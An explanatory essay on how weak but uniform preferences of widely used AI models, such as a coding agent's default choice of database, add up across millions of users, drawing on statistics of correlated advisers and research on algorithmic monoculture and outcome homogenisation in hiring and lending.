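# How weak but uniform AI preferences can shape outcomes across millions of users

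## What a weak, uniform preference is

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that responds to written requests with text, computer code or actions on a computer. Companies offer these models to the public as assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Many requests have more than one acceptable answer. When someone asks for a good laptop or a name for a character in a story, the model has to make a choice the person left open. If the same model answers a very large number of people and tends to choose in one direction, that tendency can affect which products sell or which components are used in software. This can happen even if the model barely influences any one person and no part of the system has that outcome as a goal.

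In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later, the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That figure counts monthly users and had grown by 350 million in a year, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The two totals can't be added together, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both products. They also leave out people who use the same models through other companies' software.

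### One set of weights, many conversations

Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the program turns the text it receives into the text it returns. The company then copies the weights onto many machines in its data centres, so a programmer in Lagos and another in Lyon may reach different machines with identical weights. Ordinary use does not change the weights. When an assistant seems to remember a returning user, the product has usually saved some notes and inserted them before the new request.

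The input text, then, is what varies from one conversation to the next. It includes the request, any files the user attaches, the saved notes, and the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the company places before anything the user writes. People who send similar text tend to get similar responses.

Users who ask an assistant the same question get different text. The model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software then normally picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A different pick early in a reply can lead to a different recommendation at the end.

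This kind of randomness makes individual answers vary but doesn't change their average. Suppose a request has a 60% chance of producing option A and a 40% chance of producing option B. No single user can predict which she will get. Among a thousand users who send that request, about 600 will get A, typically give or take 15 or so. Among a million, about 600,000 will get A, typically give or take about 500, which is a twentieth of one percentage point. Chance determines which users get A, but the weights, which all the users share, determine about how many do. Removing the randomness would make the effect larger, because software that always chose the most likely option would give A to everyone.

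The phrase "one set of weights" simplifies somewhat. Companies run several models at once, often including a cheaper one for people who do not pay, and they replace their models every few months. A tendency may also come from the system prompt rather than the weights. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) define character as a set of stable behavioural dispositions, and they count the system prompt and any output filters as part of an AI system's character along with the weights. The source makes little difference here, since a company also gives the same system prompt to many users.

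### From preference to lean

A programmer building a web application with a coding agent, an assistant that can edit files and run commands, types "add a database" without naming one. Many database systems would do the job. The example comes from *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), which points out that Anthropic's agent doesn't only suggest a database. It also installs the packages, configures the connection and commits the code, so the application will run on the database the agent picks.

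In everyday speech a preference is a liking, and whether language models have any is an open question. The argument about shared influence requires only a *lean*, which is a model's tendency to favour one option over another when the user's instructions leave the choice open. Researchers can find a lean without a theory of what goes on inside the model, by sending the same sort of open request many times and counting the replies. Ong and Vikati did this with 2,430 prompts that named no tools. They call the result a revealed-preference study, borrowing the economists' term for preferences inferred from what someone picks. In the 125 replies with an identifiable choice of database, the agent chose PostgreSQL (a free, long-established system) 58% of the time, Supabase (a hosted service) 24%, and SQLite (which keeps its data in a single file) 16%. MongoDB, a well-known rival, was never its first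 choice, though the agent offered it as an alternative 17 times.

Those shares pool several kinds of project, and Supabase was chosen mainly for applications that run in the user's browser, so part of the spread reflects differences between projects rather than chance. The shares also depend on what counts as a single option. Supabase is built on PostgreSQL, so counting by underlying technology would put the lean toward PostgreSQL at 82%.

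A lean is *weak* if it shifts the odds only slightly, or if it gives way when the user objects. A lean can be weak in one sense without being weak in the other. The lean away from MongoDB was total when the prompts named no database, but a programmer who types "use MongoDB" will ordinarily get MongoDB, so that lean is weak only in the second sense. Most of the leans at issue are weak in at least the second sense, because they affect choices that users leave open and a few words are enough to override them.

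A *uniform lean* points the same way for most users, because the same model serves them all. Only the direction has to be uniform, so the answers can still vary considerably. Uniformity is also relative to a group of users. If a model favoured PostgreSQL for one kind of project and SQLite for another, its lean would be uniform within each kind, and its overall effect on which databases people use would depend on how many projects of each kind they were starting.

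Three further terms describe how a model's lean comes to affect the world. The *default* is what happens if the person choosing does nothing or says nothing. A programmer working alone has no database by default. Once she tells an agent to add one without saying which, the default is whatever the agent favours, most often PostgreSQL. The agent's lean has then set the default, though nobody decided that it should.

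*Reach* is the share of all relevant choices in which the model takes part. User counts are a poor measure of reach because 1.2 billion people a week might consult ChatGPT about their essays and never about databases. It is more informative to compare the model's use with that of the alternatives. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five that Google handles, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. That would give ChatGPT roughly one in six of the queries that go to either. OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, so the figure is reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

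*Uptake* is the share of users who end up with the model's favoured option because the model favoured it. Suppose a hundred programmers type the request and 60 finish with PostgreSQL, but 50 would have picked it anyway. The lean accounts for the other ten, so uptake is 10%, not 60%.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms the central argument is short.

1. **Lean.** Where users' instructions leave room, models favour some options over others.
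2. **Uniformity.** The lean points the same way for most users.
3. **Uptake.** Some users end up with the favoured option because the model favoured it.
4. **Aggregation.** These choices add up to a total, such as a market share or the balance of opinion on some question.
5. **Conclusion.** Therefore the total moves in the direction of the lean, although nothing in the system selected an action in order to move it.

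The first premise would fail if people always said exactly what they wanted. MacAskill and Davidson argue that they often don't, because they discover what they want as a task goes along and are open to many ways of getting it done. Their example is someone who asks an AI whom to vote for, with only weak views about the candidates and about how to think the question through. They also note that an AI's preference has less room to affect the result when a task has a correct answer that somebody can check. It has no room when the task is adding up a column of figures.

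When a request leaves room for choice, a model will almost inevitably favor some options over others. To "add a database", it has to pick one, and nothing in training would make it equally likely to pick each reasonable candidate. The model can avoid choosing by asking the user a question. Ong and Vikati found that Claude Code sometimes did this, for instance by asking how much traffic the programmer expected, but only in 136 of 2,430 replies (about 6%).

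Shared weights are the main reason to believe the second premise, but they don't prove it, because the same weights can produce opposite preferences in response to different text. If a model favoured one option for half its users and the rival option for the other half, the effects would largely cancel out, however strong each was. So each preference needs its own check for uniformity.

Uptake is harder to establish than lean because it depends on what people would have done otherwise. A model whose odds exactly matched its users' habits would have a lean but change nothing in total. In their experiment, Ong and Vikati ran the agent on four sample projects and wiped its changes after each prompt. No programmers took part, so the figures measure the model's lean but not whether users would have accepted its choices. Uptake also depends on what the user has asked the model to do. A user who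 asks for advice must still act on it, whereas one who delegates the job gets the model's pick unless she steps in.

MacAskill and Davidson argue in their fourth premise that an effect can be modest in any one interaction and still be enormous in total across hundreds of millions of them. They do not measure this, but the arithmetic is simple. If a coding agent takes part in 30% of new projects and its lean toward PostgreSQL changes the choice of database in 10% of those, PostgreSQL gains 3% of all new projects. For an individual programmer using the agent, the lean has a one-in-ten chance of changing a choice she had not thought about, but a company that sells a competing database would notice the loss.

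They also describe the opposing view that nudges from an AI will rarely have large effects, because people keep the final say and because market forces and leaders' priorities matter far more. Their example is how an AI company divides its computing power between safety research and making its models more capable. The objection is persuasive for a decision like that, which executives argue over for weeks. It is much weaker for the choice of database, where nobody had a preference to compete with the nudge. The argument that weak preferences matter is therefore strongest for choices that are numerous and that few people care about individually.

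The conclusion follows from the four premises more or less by addition, so the dispute is mainly over how large the effect is. Even if all four premises are true, a lean's reach or uptake can be so small that nobody could detect the result.

### What the argument leaves open

A weak, uniform preference for PostgreSQL can shape outcomes across many users even if the model has no goal of increasing PostgreSQL's market share. An agent working on one programmer's files ordinarily doesn't track which databases are installed elsewhere. If PostgreSQL's market share doubled overnight, the agent would be just as likely to choose it for the same request the next morning. A system engaged in goal-directed optimisation would behave differently, because it selects actions for their effect on an outcome and would change them if they stopped producing it. Some models may pursue goals as well, and a company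 might deliberately train a preference into its model in order to sell something. In that second case, the company intends the outcome, but the model still needs only the preference to produce it.

A uniform lean isn't necessarily harmful. PostgreSQL may be the right choice for most of these projects, in which case the lean spares many people a worse one. Ong and Vikati say they cannot separate the quality of a tool from how often it appears in the training data. Both explanations fit today's counts, but they would predict different counts if somebody released a better database that the training text never mentioned. MacAskill and Davidson discuss much weightier cases, such as whether an AI should refuse to help a general who is planning a coup, and they claim only that the AI's disposition matters a great deal "either way". Calling a shift harmful requires a further premise about what the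 total should have been, and people who accept the whole argument can disagree about that premise. One person might compare the result with what well-informed programmers would have chosen for themselves. Another might care more about how many different databases stay in use, and would object to the same lean even if every programmer was content with the database she got.

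## Why a shared push does not average out

Under the aggregation premise, the number of choices a model's lean changes equals the number of choices people make, times the model's reach, times uptake among the people who consult it. Suppose that people in one country make 10 million choices a year between two products, A and B, and that without an assistant they would split evenly. A model that leans toward A takes part in a fifth of those choices, and 5% of the people who consult it buy A when they would otherwise have bought B. The lean then changes 10,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 100,000 choices and raises A's share from 50% to 51%.

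Totals also vary by chance. If each of the 10 million choices were an independent coin flip, the number of people choosing A would have a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the average) of about 1,600, which is half the square root of 10 million. A lean of one percentage point moves that number by 100,000, or more than sixty standard deviations.

In small groups, chance has a larger effect than the lean, because the effect of chance grows with the square root of the number of choices, while the lean's effect grows in proportion to the number itself. In 100 choices, a one-point shift adds one buyer of A on average, while chance typically adds or removes five, so a shopkeeper with 100 customers could not detect the lean from her own sales. The two effects are equal at 2,500 choices, where each amounts to 25 buyers.

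### One adviser and a thousand

Before language models, people took advice from shop assistants, newspaper columnists and colleagues, who all had leans too. Suppose 1,000 such advisers divide the 10 million choices equally. One raises A's share among her clients by six points, another lowers it by three, and across all of them the leans average zero with a standard deviation of five points. If the leans are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 5/√1000, or about 0.16 points, so together the advisers typically move the total by about 16,000 choices. If a single adviser with a lean drawn from the same distribution serves everybody instead, the standard deviation stays at five points, or 500,000 choices.

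The typical push on each client is the same size whether clients have many different advisers or all share one. Sharing one adviser removes the cancellation that occurs when some advisers' clients buy more of A and others' buy less. The total shift may still be small, since the single adviser may happen to have almost no lean on this question, but the range of likely results is about thirty times wider.

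Anthropic makes the same comparison in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them toward its views could have "an outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same.

Real advisers are rarely independent. Booksellers read the same reviews, and financial advisers sit the same examinations. To cover these intermediate cases, let each lean have standard deviation s, and let any two leans have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the sum of k leans has k terms of s², one for each adviser, and k(k − 1) terms of rs², one for each pair taken in either order. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

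s²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With r = 0, this reduces to s²/k, and the leans cancel as before. With r = 1, it is s², as if there were only one adviser. With r = 0.3, the average of the thousand advisers has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, more than half the five points for a single adviser. Adding more advisers would hardly reduce it, because the standard deviation can't fall below s√r, which is also about 2.7.

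Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the formula to hiring panels and peer review, and converts it into an effective number of independent judges, k/(1 + (k − 1)r). Twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Their random errors cancel, so the panel becomes more consistent but stays almost as biased as any one member. Similarly, 1,000 advisers whose biases have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones.

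Researchers have estimated r for language models, mainly because developers use panels of models to grade other models' work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the sentences in each pair were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated product labelling for online shops, reports a similar correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and prompt, with 0.53 within model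 families and 0.34 between them.

On these figures, a population spread evenly across the leading models would have the equivalent of about two or three independent advisers. This inference is loose, because both studies measured errors on questions with a right answer. The models' leanings on open questions could be either more or less alike than their errors, and models that lean in opposite directions offset each other.

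### Why weak pushes move the nearly indifferent

The calculations so far take uptake as given, but a simple model of choice helps explain it. In this model, each person has a net preference, a number that is positive if her own reasons favour A and negative if they favour B, and she chooses according to its sign. These numbers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and are measured in standard deviations. A push toward A adds 0.1 to everyone's number, so the only people who change their choice are those who started between −0.1 and 0. These are *near-indifferent users*, whose own reasons for either option are so balanced that a small push decides their choice.

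The number of people in that narrow band depends on where opinion stands.

| Average net preference | Choose A without the push | Choose A with the push | Switch to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (opinion is balanced) | 50.0% | 54.0% | 4.0% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 18.4% | 2.5% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |

The same push moves nearly seven times as many people where opinion is balanced as where the average person stands two standard deviations against A. It also moves more people when balanced opinion is less spread out. If preferences are spread half as widely around zero, the same push equals 0.2 standard deviations and moves 7.9% of people. This is a reason to expect more people to adopt an AI's preference about database systems than about presidential candidates.

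A person who switches from B to A loses little by her own standards, because her preference for B was weaker than the push. But a change that is small as a share of the population can be large for an unpopular product. In the bottom row of the table, A gains only 0.6% of the population, which raises its sales by about a quarter.

The model is crude because it gives everyone a push of the same size. People who know a subject well may ignore the advice, and people with no settled view may give it extra weight. Both tendencies would further concentrate the effect on people who are nearly indifferent.

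A test on skilled forecasters found no sign that models had influenced them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 comes from the method. It subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast, so even uninformed forecasters who stayed near 50% would have highly correlated errors. Spiro then took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and checked whether the site's human forecasts had moved toward the models' answers. The forecasts had moved that way, but no further than a general movement toward the truth would explain.

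The model of choice would predict this for people with firm, well-founded views, and the site's combined forecast was much more accurate than any of the three models. But the evidence is weak, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, and the later forecasts were made as little as two months after the launch.

### Outcomes that depend on totals

A shift in a total matters most when something else depends on that total. Market share is the clearest example, since each changed choice takes a sale from one company and gives it to another, and investors and suppliers respond to the sum. In an election, a small shift changes the winner only if the race is close. If a lean moves 1% of 10 million voters from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 200,000 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. That would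 reverse a loss by fewer than 200,000 votes, but it would not change the winner of a 60–40 race.

Technical standards are settled by many people's choices, with no set date for the decision. Programmers and manufacturers want to use what most others use, so a modest early lead can bring in people who were waiting to see which option would win, and copying between users may then enlarge that lead.

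Other outcomes depend on each case alone. Whether one patient gets the right diagnosis does not depend on what the same model told other patients. A biased model could harm a great many patients, and the harms would add up, but there is no tipping point beyond which the total has a further effect.

A shared push can also cancel out in a comparison. Arbuzov notes that a shift common to a whole pool of candidates doesn't change their ranking but does change how many meet a fixed cutoff. Suppose a model scores every scholarship essay two points too high. If there are ten scholarships, the same ten students win, but if everyone who scores above 60 gets one, more students win. A preference for one style of essay can change who wins even when the number of scholarships is fixed, because it raises some scores and not others.

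The arithmetic is also of little use for rare decisions with very high stakes. MacAskill and Davidson argue that an AI's character can matter in these as well as in common, low-stakes decisions. One of their historical examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. If an AI system had held his post, a lean that made one choice one percentage point more likely would have had a one-in-a-hundred chance of changing the decision. Small effects can't add up over a single decision, so only a strong disposition would make much difference.

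### Whether small effects accumulate or fade

Psychologists have argued over much the same arithmetic for forty years. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, Abelson (1985) asked how much of the variance in a single turn at bat in major-league baseball, where the batter either gets a hit or doesn't, comes from differences in skill. Batting averages at the time had a mean of about .270 and a standard deviation of about .025. The variance due to skill is therefore about .025² and the total is close to .27 × .73, so skill accounts for about 0.3% of the variance. When Abelson asked staff and graduate students in Yale's psychology department the same question, the median of their 61 answers was 25%.

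Their intuition had some basis, because skill matters greatly over a season. A batter's skill persists from one turn to the next while his luck varies, so most of the luck cancels over hundreds of turns. Abelson concluded that a tiny effect can be important if it accumulates. His examples included advertising and "repeated decisions by ideologically similar policy makers", which fairly describes many copies of one model.

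In baseball the effect accumulates in one person over time. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, extended the point to many people on a single occasion. They imagine a political consultant choosing between two television advertisements for an audience of 30 million, where the choice of advertisement correlates with success at only 0.05. By a standard conversion they describe, the advertisements would have success rates of 52.5% and 47.5%, so the better one would persuade 1.5 million more people.

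Anvari, Kievit and colleagues (2023), in *Not all effects are indispensable*, objected that their field was going from dismissing every small effect to accepting every one. Of 48 citations of one recent defence of small effects, 31 used it to justify the importance of a finding, and none of the citing articles considered a counterargument. Primbs and colleagues (2022) also worried about a "blanket justification" for small effects. Davis-Stober and colleagues (2023) recall an older point by the psychologist Jacob Cohen that supports this concern. Two populations never have exactly the same average, so in a trivial sense every effect exists. Likewise, finding a lean in an AI proves little until somebody estimates how many people it reaches and how often they follow it.

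Anvari and colleagues want researchers to name the mechanisms that would shrink an effect outside the laboratory as well as those that would enlarge it. People get used to a repeated stimulus, and they may resist attempts to influence them. Some quantities, such as a person's general happiness, gradually return to their earlier level. An effect may also fail to carry over to a different population. American programmes to strengthen marriages drew on research with middle-class couples but served poorer ones. Of eight sites, one showed a positive effect, six showed none and one showed a negative effect. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* gives two reasons why changes of opinion in survey experiments might fade. Participants may forget, or they may at first give the answers they think the researchers want.

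A more technical objection is that the baseball example overstates how readily small effects accumulate. According to *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (2026), psychological research is unlikely to meet Abelson's restrictive assumptions, and long-term effects can be smaller than short-term ones even if nobody gets used to anything.

The standard deviation of 1,600 for 10 million coin flips assumes that buyers choose independently, but real buyers see the same prices, advertisements and news. If any two buyers' choices have a correlation of just 0.001, the formula for correlated advisers gives the total for A a standard deviation of about 158,000. The lean still changes 100,000 choices, but that shift is now hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between years.

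This makes uptake hard to measure from sales figures. Randomly assigning users to two versions of a model would avoid this problem, because both groups would see the same prices and news. But the experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point.

How much fading matters depends on what the lean changes. Habituation and forgetting matter most when an effect has to build up in the same person, as when years of conversation with an assistant gradually alter someone's politics. The 100,000 changed purchases don't need to build up, because each buyer chooses once and still owns the product after forgetting the advice. Funder and Ozer draw a similar distinction between an effect and its consequences. In their example, a woman who comes home exhausted from work is slightly more likely to quarrel with her husband. Her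 tiredness is gone by morning, but the extra quarrels might accumulate over two years.

Resistance is a more serious problem for the aggregation argument because it can lower uptake the first time a user is pushed. But users can only resist a push they notice, and a programmer who asks for a database and gets a working one has little to notice. A shift in opinion about a candidate has to last until polling day to affect the vote, whereas a programmer who accepts PostgreSQL without considering alternatives may still be running it years later.

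## Algorithmic monoculture and outcome homogenisation

In farming, monoculture means planting a single crop over a large area, which exposes the whole harvest to one disease. Computer scientists borrowed the word for *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that share parts such as training data. Most of their research concerns employers and lenders who screen applicants. An AI assistant that picks databases for many programmers also creates a monoculture, so this theory is the closest existing one to the argument about weak but uniform preferences, although parts of it do not fit.

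*Outcome homogenisation* occurs when the same people get the same result from every decision-maker more often than they would if the decisions were independent. Monoculture is one possible cause. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) points out that hiring managers often agreed with one another before anyone used algorithms, because their companies had similar needs or they shared the same prejudices. Monoculture also doesn't guarantee homogenisation. If several companies use one program but each uses it to assess how well an applicant fits its own vacancy, she may fail at one company and pass at the next.

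### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm in ordinary conditions, even if it is more accurate than the human judgement it replaces. The comparison with farming misses this, because it suggests that a shared algorithm is dangerous only when something unexpected happens, such as a new disease reaching the crop.

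In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has the same value to both firms, but neither firm can see it. Instead, each firm relies on a ranking that contains errors, and chooses beforehand whether to get it from its own human evaluator or from an algorithm. The human evaluators' errors are independent of each other. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate on its own list who is still available.

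Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. Kleinberg and Raghavan use the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2 for the human evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm, a human evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is as follows.

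| Where the firms get their rankings | Firm using the algorithm | Firm using its own evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Both from their own evaluators | – | 1.241 |
| One from each source | 1.282 | 1.227 |
| Both from the algorithm | 1.239 | – |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does. If its rival uses an evaluator, switching to the algorithm raises its result from 1.241 to 1.282. If its rival uses the algorithm, switching raises it from 1.227 to 1.239. So both firms adopt the algorithm and end up with 1.239, slightly less than the 1.241 each had when both used evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can lengthen every driver's journey.

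The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms use the same ranking, an error that makes the first firm overlook a good candidate makes the second overlook her too. A separate ranking gives the second firm another chance to find her. In the example, the best candidate goes unhired 12.4% of the time if both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% of the time if they use separate evaluators, even though each evaluator is less accurate than the algorithm.

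Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two conditions are enough to produce the paradox. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list. This makes a second, independent ranking valuable. The second condition is that a firm hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because a rival that chooses badly leaves better candidates available.

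The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators and improves it until a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or an evaluator. By the second condition, a firm using an evaluator does better if its rival also uses one. Both firms would therefore gain by switching from the algorithm to their evaluators together, though neither would gain by switching alone. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it, but both are still worse off than if they both used evaluators.

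The paradox disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In the example with three candidates, it arises only when the algorithm's factor is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm would not always choose the algorithm, and above it, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm.

### How large the loss can be

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one with three candidates and normally distributed errors, sharing the algorithm lowered the total value of the hires by about 4%. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm's result fell from roughly 0.552 to 0.551. In the Plackett–Luce model, a standard model of noisy rankings, sharing does no harm because the second name on a shared list is as good on average as the first available name on a new one. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm did better with its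 rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

They left open how bad the loss could get. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, answered this for a more general version of the model, with any number of firms and sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the earlier paper.) The price of anarchy is the highest total value of hires that firms could achieve by coordinating, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing its own choice alone. They proved that this ratio is at most 2. If coordinated firms could hire people worth 100 in total, firms that each pursue their own interest will hire people worth at least 50.

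The proof compares the people hired in equilibrium with those hired under the best arrangement. Some people hired under the best arrangement would already have gone to an earlier firm in equilibrium. If they account for at least half of the best total value, the equilibrium also reaches half, because it includes them. Otherwise, most of the value comes from people who would still have been available when their firm's turn came. Each firm could have switched to the source of advice it uses in the best arrangement and expected a hire at least as good. No firm gains by switching in equilibrium, so the firms' hires must already be worth at least half of the best total.

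They conclude that monoculture in such markets does "not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare. A guarantee of half the best result would not satisfy many employers, but the loss can't keep growing as more firms join. Their example of the ratio approaching 2 is also extreme, because only two people in an enormous pool have any value to employers.

The guarantee requires every source of advice to be more likely to rank any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, wherever the other candidates are ranked. A strong lean can break this condition. For example, if an algorithm reliably ranks graduates of one university above better candidates from elsewhere, the limit of 2 no longer applies. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos prove a looser limit of 1 + 1/(1 − δ)² when the right order is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one. This limit is 5 when δ = 0.5. With no restriction on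 the advice, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

The condition often still holds when the AI's preference is weak. If the preference lowers the chance of ranking two candidates in the right order from 80% to 70%, the right order is still more likely than the wrong one. When the candidates are almost equal in value, even a weak preference can make the wrong order more likely, but the firm then loses very little from the mistake.

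### Who goes without a job

Real labour markets have many employers, and applicants choose among offers. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models such a market and compares the case where all firms share one score for each applicant with the case where each firm produces its own. In the model, a firm makes an offer to anyone who scores above its cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best.

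With separate scores, an applicant needs only one firm to rate her above the cutoff, so her highest score decides whether she gets a job. When there are many firms, nearly everyone gets a lucky score somewhere, so luck no longer distinguishes applicants and the jobs go almost entirely to the best ones. With a shared score, an unlucky score counts against an applicant at every firm, and adding firms doesn't correct it. Separate scoring has this advantage only if extreme scoring errors are rare. According to Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, later work by Peng and Garg found that if very large errors are common enough, separate scoring by many firms resembles a lottery.

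The same number of people go without jobs whether or not firms share a score. In one of Peng and Garg's simulations, 1,000 applicants compete for 500 openings at 25 firms, so 500 are left without a job under any hiring method. Sharing a score lowers the cutoff and changes who gets through. It also helps successful applicants, because anyone who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them and can take her first choice. Applicants also gain nothing by sending out more applications, whereas when firms score separately, doing so favours people who can afford it. Among students who applied to American colleges through the Common Application in 2021–22, those who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

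Hedden and Raghavan challenge the fear that rejection by one employer means rejection by all, pointing out that the number of jobs is fixed. Once the first firm hires its top candidate, the runner-up becomes the top candidate for the next firm. They also argue that separate algorithms are not inherently more accurate than a shared one. In their simulations, a shared algorithm that averaged every firm's estimates led to better hires than the firms' separate algorithms, because each decision used all the firms' information. They concede that building such an algorithm may be impractical.

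### Measuring homogenisation

To detect outcome homogenisation, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues compare two rates. One is the observed share of people who fail with every decision-maker. The other is the share that would do so if the decisions were independent, which is the product of the separate failure rates:

homogenisation = (observed rate of failing everywhere) / (failure rate 1 × failure rate 2 × … × failure rate k)

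A ratio of 1 matches what independent decisions would produce, and a higher ratio indicates homogenisation. Suppose three lenders each reject 20% of applicants. If they decide independently, all three reject 0.8% of applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they use the same model on the same information, they all reject the same 20%, and the ratio is 20 / 0.8 = 25.

The highest possible ratio depends on the rejection rates. If the three lenders each rejected half their applicants, independent decisions would leave 12.5% of applicants with no loan and identical decisions would leave 50%, a ratio of only 4. A ratio of 4 therefore indicates complete agreement in this market, but only modest agreement in a market with much lower rejection rates.

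In 2022 Bommasani, Creel and colleagues used the measure to test what they called the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from shared parts produce more homogeneous outcomes. They first trained models on German credit records and American census data, counting a wrong prediction as a failure. The models for different tasks learned either from the same sample of people or from separate samples of the same size, drawn from the same source. Sharing a sample usually raised the ratio but barely changed the error rates, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the difference. The ratio was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, which suggests that models can repeatedly fail the same person without her group standing out.

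Their second set of experiments tested foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks, and gave less support to the hypothesis. On photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models adapted from a shared foundation model, the opposite of what they had predicted. Adapting a foundation model by training only a final layer produced more homogeneous results than adjusting the whole model.

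Evidence from actual employers came four years later. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. Pymetrics trained a model for each client on how people already doing the job played the games, though 42 models served more than one employer. On average, the models recommended against 41.8% of applications, which usually meant rejection.

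Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation, and among those who applied for ten, 4% received none. If every application had independently faced the average chance of rejection, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues used a more careful baseline based on each position's own rejection rate, and the observed figures still exceeded it at every number of applications. They also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and the least successful applicant passed 52. But when they simulated a wider search among related positions, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if rejections were independent.

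For comparison, they reanalysed an earlier study in which researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Those applicants were rejected by every company they applied to about as often as would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The contrast is suggestive, but the earlier researchers had designed their applicants to be equally appealing apart from the traits under study, such as race and age. Real applicants differ in ability, and someone who does badly on one company's games might do badly on another's. Some of the excess in total rejections among pymetrics applicants could therefore have appeared even if every employer had used a different supplier. pymetrics also reused people's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor result could affect several applications.

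### How much agreement is too much

Researchers who compare language models face the same difficulty, because hard questions have the same effect as weak applicants. Suppose two models each answer 75% of test questions correctly. If their successes were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of questions. Now suppose that half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that on the other half each model is right half the time, independently of the other. Each model still scores 75%, but they now agree on 75% of questions. The extra agreement comes entirely from the mixture of easy and hard questions.

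Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that differences in question difficulty account for much of the agreement between language models reported in earlier studies. They analysed 72 models on 14,042 questions and another 451 on 11,994, using a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, the correlations between models shrank greatly, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

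The correction can also hide a real monoculture, because it estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If every model in the comparison has the same weakness, the questions that expose it look hard, and the weakness doesn't show up in the results. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they appeared almost unrelated. When models from other companies were added, some of which got the same questions right, the OpenAI models turned out to be strongly correlated. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

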